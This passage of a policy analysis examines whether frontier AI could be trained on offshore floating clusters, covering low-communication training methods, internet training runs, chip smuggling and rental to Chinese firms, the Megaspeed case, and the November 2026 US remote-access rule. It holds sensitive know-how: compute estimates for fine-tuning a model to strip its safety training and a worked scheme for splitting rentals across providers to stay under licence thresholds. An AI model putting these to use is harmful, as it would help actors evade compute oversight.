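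A trillion-weight model in 16-bit numbers is 2 terabytes, which takes 4.4 hours to send over a node's 1-gigabit-per-second satellite link. An update is just as big, because it contains a correction for every weight. After each training step, every node has to send its own corrections and receive the combined ones, which takes nearly nine hours, while the step itself might take only a few seconds to compute.

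Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needed about 235,000 of these steps. A trillion-weight model trained for the same number of steps would spend about 240 years communicating over the satellite links. DeepSeek v3 would have taken 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads at 60 megabits per second.

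Lasers would make communication between satellites much faster. At the 800 gigabits per second that Google's engineers achieved on a laboratory bench, sending one copy would take 20 seconds. Even then, 235,000 exchanges in both directions would add more than 100 days to the run, unless each satellite had several such links or the developer found a way to communicate less.

### Training with less communication

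*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. The companies mainly want to get around the shortage of electricity in any one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Dedicated optical fibre can connect those sites but not a fleet of drifting nodes, so the fleet's operator would be in much the same position as a community of volunteers.

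The best-known method for slow connections is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site receives a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round, and sends only this difference.
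4. The sites average the differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and begins another round.

The result isn't quite the same as in ordinary training, because the copies diverge during each round and averaging them doesn't fully correct for this. Douillard and colleagues found that the model was only slightly worse with 500 steps between exchanges, which cut communication by a factor of 500.

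Later methods also make each exchange smaller. The developer can round the differences to 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter or an eighth of the space of the usual 32-bit ones. SparseLoCo sends only the largest differences. Systems like this often save what they leave out and add it to a later exchange, so small corrections aren't lost. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep computing, which reduces their idle time.

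Pluralis Research, a startup, splits a model among participants instead of giving each one a full copy. Each participant holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. Pluralis has compressed these results by a factor of up to 100. People with small chips can take part, and the method becomes more practical as models grow, because the computation increases faster than the data participants must exchange.

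With 500 steps between exchanges, the trillion-weight model's 235,000 training steps would require 470 exchanges, and total communication time would fall from 240 years to 174 days. Sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would reduce it to 44 days, and much of that could overlap with computation. In theory, the satellite links would no longer rule out a 100-day run.

One of the two remaining obstacles for a fleet of nodes is memory. Training software typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 terabytes, but 150 H100s have only 12 terabytes in total. The developer would need bigger nodes, software that uses less memory, a smaller model or a method like Pluralis's.

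The other obstacle is that DiLoCo wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one site to get the same result. Extending this trend, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much. By the same rule, 70 nodes would need 2.3 times as much, so BlueSea's 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained at a single site with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five thousand nodes with a total of one gigawatt of power would do no better than Grok 4's training run. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the tests, and better methods may reduce the waste.

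The number of separate sites matters much more than the distance between them. Two barges with 5,000 chips each would lose only about an eighth of their compute under this rule. Anyone trying to train a large model at sea would therefore want a few large vessels. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's concern about secret training runs split across groups of around 5,000 chips, which is more efficient than splitting a run across thousands of home computers.

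### The largest runs over the internet

Developers have tested these methods on real models, although much smaller ones. The table lists the main runs that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025.

| Run | Developer | Weights | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Trained from scratch on a trillion tokens; 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Trained from scratch, with the model divided among participants |
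| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Large run from scratch |
| Covenant72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Still in training in December 2025 |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model, with over 800 participating machines |

INTELLECT-1 shows how modest the techniques can be. The participants trained alone for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes sharing their updates in 8-bit form. Epoch AI estimates that the model performs about as well as a small conventional model trained with similar compute at around the same time. This suggests that the slow links did little to reduce performance at that scale. It also means that one of the largest internet runs produced a model about as good as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which many people could run on a laptop.

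INTELLECT-1, the Protocol Model and Consilience used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks combining the newer techniques could support much larger runs, and that the main difficulty is getting enough chips. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, a little under a quarter of the rate BlueSea would reach. At that speed, Templar could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

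Training runs over the internet became 600,000 times larger between 2020 and 2025, or about 20 times larger each year, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. But Epoch AI thinks the networks are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier run this decade.

Anthropic's disclosure makes the gap look smaller. If the target is 10²⁶ FLOP instead of Grok 4's total, the largest of the three runs was about 170 times too small. At twentyfold growth a year, developers would close that gap less than two years after the end of 2025. But the networks would have to keep attracting chips at an extraordinary rate, and a run with thousands of participants would waste much of its compute.

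Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered machines. In INTELLECT-2, participants used copies of the model to attempt problems and sent back their answers. A smaller group of machines scored the attempts and updated the weights. The copies could be a few updates out of date, so participants didn't have to wait for the latest version. The machines producing the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines updating the weights. Panthalassa plans a similar division between its nodes and a cluster on land.

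Reinforcement learning, which can run on machines with poor connections, now accounts for a lot of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this second stage of training, because it measures how well a model predicts text after the first. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A developer could therefore improve a good base model substantially on a poorly connected cluster, though it would first have to obtain the base model.

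### Who has the money, the chips and the knowledge

The organisations best able to train a frontier model at sea have little reason to do it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so BlueSea's chips would cost about as much as it spent in three days. A large AI company also has the engineers, the data and years of experience with failed runs. But it has far bigger clusters on land, and its offices, customers and investors would still be subject to national law if it moved the training offshore. It might put chips at sea to get more electricity, but doing so to avoid regulation would be expensive and largely ineffective.

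A state or a state-backed company could protect a cluster better than any private owner. If the cluster were on a government ship, foreign navies could not lawfully board it. But most states have neither the chips nor the people to train a frontier model. China has the people, and although it is short of advanced chips, it can assemble 10,000 of them on land. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Since Colossus 2 is the largest, it must have at least the capacity of New Carlisle, which means Horinger has the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s or more, five times as many as BlueSea.

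A state that wanted secrecy would also do better on land, where it controls who can enter the building. Satellites can photograph a barge, and other countries' ships can sail up to it. The sea would make sense for a state that had chips and money but not enough land or electricity, and such a state might not be hiding anything.

A company barred from buying advanced chips has the clearest motive to evade the rules. It may already have excellent engineers but lacks hardware. Trade data cited by Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 H100s, ten times BlueSea's total, although smuggled chips probably cost more. But a company that obtains smuggled chips can use them at home. A barge doesn't make them easier to buy, since the seller breaks the same export rules wherever the chips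 end up. Renting chips that are legally in another country is usually easier and doesn't require a barge.

Del Complex pretended to be looking for customers among rich private groups. A billionaire or an investment fund could afford to spend several hundred million dollars, and chips are plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, more than half of them probably used by someone other than the leading AI developers. A group with no record of export violations might buy 10,000 chips without much trouble.

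The group would not know how to use the chips well. Developers learn which methods work by running many smaller experiments before committing to a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describes these experiments as essential. They are also expensive. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, many times the cost of any single run. The group could hire experienced people and start from published methods, but 100 days on 10,000 chips leaves no time for a second attempt.

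Grok 4 shows that compute alone is not enough. xAI trained it on more data than any previous model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements its competitors had made. A newcomer on a barge would have much less compute than xAI and presumably worse algorithms.

Volunteers, by contrast, are willing to pool their computers but don't have enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's own machines and reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network at that speed could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a little less than BlueSea. This estimate is generous, because protein simulations need less communication between machines than training does, and many home computers have too little memory for a large model. Splitting the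 work across thousands of sites would waste some computation and reduce the total further.

A network that paid its participants might attract far more hardware. Epoch AI points to Bitcoin, whose miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money could buy a gigawatt of AI chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only illustrates how much people will invest when a network rewards them. Bitcoin miners are paid in a currency they can sell at once, while the organizers of a training network would have to persuade investors that its model will earn money later. They would also have to recruit in public, which makes such a network a poor choice for a secret project. The network wouldn't need to operate on the high seas, since its computers are already in people's homes and offices, under the laws of many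 countries.

### Running or adapting an existing model

Most people who want a powerful model don't need to train one. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and others could have theirs stolen. A trillion-weight model fits on a single drive, and running it requires only enough memory to hold it. With 16-bit weights, that takes 25 H100s, which fit in four standard servers drawing about 41 kilowatts. With 8-bit weights, the model would fit on the 23 chips that Ocean-3 can power.

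Adapting a model also takes far less compute than training it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which matches the figures for INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²²). Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens of specialised text, perhaps to remove its safety training or teach it a particular skill, would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP even if every weight were used for every token. BlueSea could do that in 25 minutes. A single node with 150 H100s could do it in little more than a day, using a common method that saves memory by adjusting only a small part of the weights.

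Reinforcement learning can take much longer than this, but INTELLECT-2 shows that a startup can do it on a 32-billion-weight model with several hundred participating machines. The project's team downloaded the underlying model, QwQ-32B, rather than training it.

A small cluster at sea could be used to do a lot of harm or good with far less computing power than frontier training requires. But four servers fit in a garage, and anyone who can hide them there has no reason to pay for a vessel.

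### How cheaper training moves the line

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. BlueSea could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months, or in five with 8-bit numbers. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cluster large enough for the final training run may therefore be much too small for the research needed to design that run.

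Nesov guesses that improvements since Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 may have made training about three times more efficient. If so, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would now take 10²⁶ FLOP to train instead of 3 × 10²⁶. Another improvement of the same size would reduce this to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within reach of BlueSea's 100-day run.

By then Fable 5.0 would no longer be at the frontier. Anthropic had already trained a much stronger model by November 2026, and the same improvements help large clusters too. A small cluster could therefore stay behind permanently and still become more dangerous every year. backslashN worries that clusters too small for governments to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows.

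The cost of running a model is falling even faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That will let a small cluster run better models, but it doesn't help its owner train them.

The owner would also need to learn the new training methods. Leading developers keep many of theirs secret, so a private group would have to wait for someone to publish them, hire someone who knew them or rediscover them with its own experiments. The delay could be short, because engineers change jobs and Google DeepMind developed and published many of the methods for training over slow links.

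## Computing power rented across borders: documented cases

Renting chips costs much less up front than buying a cluster and putting it on a barge. In late November 2026, renting one Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour, according to a price index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A B300 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so 4,000 to 4,500 B300s could match BlueSea's 10,000 H100s. Renting them for 100 days at that price would cost about $70–80 million, compared with $300 million to buy the H100s.

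### How renting works

Companies that train large models usually reserve a cluster for months or years. The provider learns who signs the contract, who pays and how many chips the customer wants, but it may not learn who ultimately owns the customer or whether the customer is acting for somebody else. A new customer who can afford a large deposit can get thousands of chips this way.

Anyone can open an account online and rent chips by the hour. The provider may know little more about the customer than an email address and a payment card. To limit fraud, the big cloud companies usually give new accounts few advanced chips, or none, until staff approve a higher limit. Smaller providers can be less strict, but a new customer who wants thousands of connected chips will normally have to talk to a salesperson.

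A reseller rents a large block of computing capacity and sublets it to customers. The company that owns the chips knows the reseller but not necessarily the customer, who can get a cluster as large as the reseller has reserved. Other intermediaries own their chips and rent only floor space and power from a data centre, so the data centre's operator may know even less about who uses the chips.

Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines from many owners, including hobbyists. The platform has the customer's account and payment details, while the machine's owner may see only that somebody has started a job. A customer can rent many machines at once, but often only the chips within a single server have fast connections to one another. Slow links limit training across several servers, just as they limit training on volunteers' computers.

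In each of these arrangements, whoever runs the hardware can measure how much power the chips draw, how busy they are and how much data goes in and out. Providers normally don't look at a customer's code or data, and a customer who rents whole servers can encrypt much of what it stores and sends. So a provider can often tell that a customer is running a large job without knowing what it is for.

### Which governments have a hold on the providers

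A government can more easily find out who is renting chips abroad if the provider is one of its own companies. Richardson and colleagues therefore recorded who operated each of the 775 data centre projects they studied.

They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If this turned up nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project and reviewed the entries by hand. The final list covers existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total investment of $360 billion.

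Richardson and colleagues combine US companies' 48% share of this investment with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The US government might therefore have some legal power over about 76% of global capacity. That figure would rise to about 88% if US companies ran the same share of the investment with no identified operator as they do of the rest. But China discloses little about its data centres, which would make the estimate too high. The search question also favoured publicised national projects and partnerships with large companies, so it may have missed many small rental firms.

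The host country's government may also be able to make the operator disclose data or change how it operates, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out.

When a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia to a customer in China, the United States cannot claim jurisdiction through the operator's nationality and has to rely on its control over the chips. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had hardware information. But an export control is most useful before delivery, when the seller can still refuse to ship.

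### What Chinese companies rent

US rules banned exporting the most advanced chips to China, but for years they allowed non-Chinese companies to buy them and rent them to Chinese customers. Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training to South-East Asia as a result. TechSpot quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called this "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally. Most of these rentals were probably legal at the time, although the US tightened its rules in November 2026.

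The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to data centres abroad would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year. The institute expected that share to reach 31% by the end of 2027, and three-quarters of those data centres were in South-East Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips*. The institute says the amount is hard to measure because providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose very little.

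ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100s, including smuggled and rented chips. On that basis, Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s abroad, nearly 500,000 of them in South-East Asia. This rough conversion combines two estimates that may not cover the same date or count the same things, but even a quarter of the rented amount would far exceed the capacity of any proposed barge data centre.

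Nscale, a British company, is one of the largest known suppliers. It had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one deal, Tencent would use 6,000 American GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s.

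Chinese demand is large enough that losing it could affect rental prices. The rental price of B300 chips fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October. Ronit Jain, whose company publishes the index, said in a Bloomberg interview republished by The Business Times that Asian providers were trying to sell spare capacity to American customers. But he also said prices had begun to fall during October, before the new rules.

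The US government may have had reasons to let Chinese companies rent computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that renting let the government see what those companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and preserved a way to apply pressure later. But the government can't have had a very clear view. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) notes that if providers track how much Chinese companies rent, they don't publish the figures or, as far as the author knows, share them with the US government.

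### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang) founded it in 2023. It had split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation reposted by World Trade Scanner. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion in little more than a year, according to company records cited in WSVN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba.

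The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) describes suspicions that the company had sent chips to China without a licence and that it was really a Chinese company, though registered in Singapore. Either would break US export rules, but renting Alibaba the use of chips in Malaysia would not necessarily break them.

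In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, US agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. This chronology comes from a joint statement by the two departments, as summarised in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

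Megaspeed kept receiving chips after Nvidia's 2025 ban. According to trade records cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), it imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025. Those chips have at least four times BlueSea's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that large shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary continued for eight months after the ban. Nvidia maintains that its ban stayed in force and that the Commerce Department allowed it to send parts and replacements. The chips may have come through other companies, but in November 2025 Nvidia also told Bloomberg that the government had said Nvidia did not need to cut Megaspeed off, and did not mention that it had supposedly done so five months earlier.

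The same month, Nvidia said that its inventory checks had found all of Megaspeed's chips where they should be. By December, Bloomberg had found that Megaspeed's imports far exceeded the hardware in its known data centres. Nvidia replied that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing equipment there, but it gave no number.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and provided computing power to customers in China from data centers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. The company said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

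At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). A year earlier he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion". He told the senators that Nvidia still had no proof against Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

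Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its chips. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about where servers were going. Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls* reports that Singapore found too little evidence to prosecute Alice Huang for espionage but barred her from returning and warned her about inaccurate company disclosures. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary and was checking whether they had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

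The best physical evidence of smuggling is a rack of 72 restricted chips in Shanghai. A company there offered the rack as collateral for a loan and listed its serial number in the paperwork. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains that Bloomberg looked the number up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The borrower says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a picture of the Shanghai site to show investors its largest data centre. The evidence shows that restricted chips reached a site linked to Alice Huang, but not who sent them, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed did.

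### How well the checks worked

Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation. In that time, it would be hard to properly examine the owners, funding and customers of a new company, especially one about to spend billions of dollars.

Nvidia's later checks also had gaps. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told US officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. Nvidia also told them it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of these said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Even an honest inspection can be difficult, because equipment often stays in boxes for weeks or months before installation.

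Gigabyte relied on its customers' promises not to divert its servers. It required these promises in writing, obtained export permits, and told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies, according to HeadTopics' *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Servers Found in Shanghai to Malaysian Customer*. A rack of servers still ended up in Shanghai, and Gigabyte asked the customer for an explanation only after journalists had found the rack.

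Malaysia's government may know less about who buys Nvidia chips in the country than the sellers do. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the trade minister asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian customers and share its know-your-customer records. The government also acknowledged that it had no specific law against re-exporting the chips.

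All of these checks were on companies that bought chips, so they are weak evidence of how carefully a provider examines someone who wants to rent them. A few known failures also can't give a failure rate, because the customers a provider turned away aren't made public. Test purchases would give better evidence. An auditor could set up a company with a hidden Chinese owner, ask a random sample of providers for clusters of increasing size and record how many agreed. This would test the checks against a fairly simple disguise, though a well-funded company could probably manage a better one.

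### How many chips reached China

Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges in one case | About $2.5 billion of servers | An accusation that no court has yet tested |
| Trade data for Malaysia, cited by Stewart | $3 billion of chips | False customs descriptions |
| Chinese loan records | Up to $270 million of equipment | Covers only collateral from companies linked to Alice Huang |
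| Press investigation | Hundreds of thousands of chips | No published count |

The criminal case is separate from Megaspeed. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with sending servers to China through a front company in South-East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Supermicro is not charged and says it was a victim. At about $264,000 per server, the price in one suspicious customs record, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,500 servers, or 76,000 chips if each server had eight. The total would be somewhat lower if the servers cost more.

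That customs record also shows the weakness of trade data. In May 2025, someone flew an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai and declared it as "storage chassis". Bloomberg noticed that the price was too high for storage equipment and that the product code was for computing servers. The shipment would have been harder to detect if the smuggler had also falsified the price and code.

The largest figure in the table comes from Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, which retells the New York Times investigation. The Times reporters visited four countries and interviewed more than 30 people, but interviews are not a reliable way to count chips. Adding the table's figures together could also count the same server more than once.

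Some figures also change meaning as other outlets repeat them. Tom's Hardware says an October 2025 investigation claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. The New York Times investigation that month reported that Megaspeed had bought $2 billion of chips. Whether any of them went to China was the question under investigation.

ChinaTalk estimated China's total number of chips in two ways instead of relying on individual cases. One analyst added up the chips from every source and got 2.7 million H100s. Another estimated how many chips China would need for its known AI work and got 2.8 million. They shared their results only after both had finished, although the second analyst admits that their errors might happen to cancel out. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled.

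Journalists and prosecutors can report only the cases they find, so the real total is probably higher than the documented one. The Shanghai rack, for example, came to light because a borrower gave its serial number to a bank, and a smuggler who didn't need a loan would have avoided that mistake. There is no way to tell from the known cases how much higher the real total is.

Rented computing power is even harder to count than smuggled chips. A smuggled chip has to cross a border and may be found years later in the wrong country. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays at its declared destination, and the clearest evidence of who is using it may be in the provider's customer records.

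## Rules on who may rent computing power

A provider's records may be the best evidence of who is using a rented chip, so a government could require the provider to keep good ones. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would do the same, but only for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

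*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) treats cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider would check customers' identities, record how many chips each one rented and for how long, report very large training runs, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Providers could do much of this without access to a customer's code. For example, a provider can tell from an invoice for 10,000 H100s over 100 days that the customer performed at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, because the chips cannot exceed their peak speed. With 8-bit numbers the limit would be twice as high, so a provider checking for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would also need to know which format the customer used.

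Providers have a financial reason to check customers poorly, since a customer they reject can rent from a competitor. The checks also don't cover anyone who owns their own chips. If BlueSea had been real, its owner could have trained a model on the barge without renting computing power.

### Two American plans that came to nothing

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make such checks compulsory. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based. The identity checks are based on a separate order, which Trump signed at the end of his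 first term. The department's new rule of November 2026 amends other regulations, so it did not bring the proposal into force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published a more ambitious plan five days before Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers and set limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a country's quota was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and the country could double it by making certain commitments to the US government.

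The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. Under the rule, cloud companies in the United States were to treat it as a warning sign if the American subsidiary of a foreign company wanted to take a trained model away (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

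The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, was the first clear US restriction on renting out advanced chips abroad. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

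The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States.

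**What the threshold means in chips.** A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. The National Law Review (2026) works out the equivalent for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
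|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much computing power, 26,900,000 TPP, each year without a licence. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw about one megawatt.

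BIS says it is concerned about computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to running them than to training them. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a thirteenth of BlueSea's total, and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But they have enough memory to run 30 copies of a trillion-weight model.

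The threshold counts only the chips that covered companies can use, so a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without a licence under section 744.24. It also combines the chips at "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough.

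A fleet of drifting nodes that trained one model together would fit this description. Six of Panthalassa's planned 200-kilowatt nodes, with about 150 H100s each, would have a combined 14.2 million TPP. Five would have 750 chips, eight short of the threshold. With newer hardware, four nodes would be enough if each could power one GB300 rack.

Adding up linked sites makes it harder for a provider to split a cluster on paper, but a customer could still split its rentals among providers. Suppose a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of 14 unrelated providers and trained one model across them with a method like DiLoCo. It would have almost as many chips as BlueSea, although it would waste about 40% of their computing power if the trend Epoch AI extrapolated from its tests held. The 14 sites might then count as linked, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips and have no reason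 to suspect that the customer was renting more elsewhere.

Under the export regulations, a supplier that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, so it can't protect itself by not asking. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to avoid the rule, and Megaspeed began as such a spin-off. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

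The checks extend to the customer's customers. A Dutch company may rent chips in Malaysia for its own business, but if it rented 2,000 of them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the supplier would need a licence because the chips would be used for a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also includes permitted customers who are "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Read literally, this could cover a European developer that rents chips and sells a Chinese business ordinary access to its chatbot. BIS will probably have to narrow or explain this wording.

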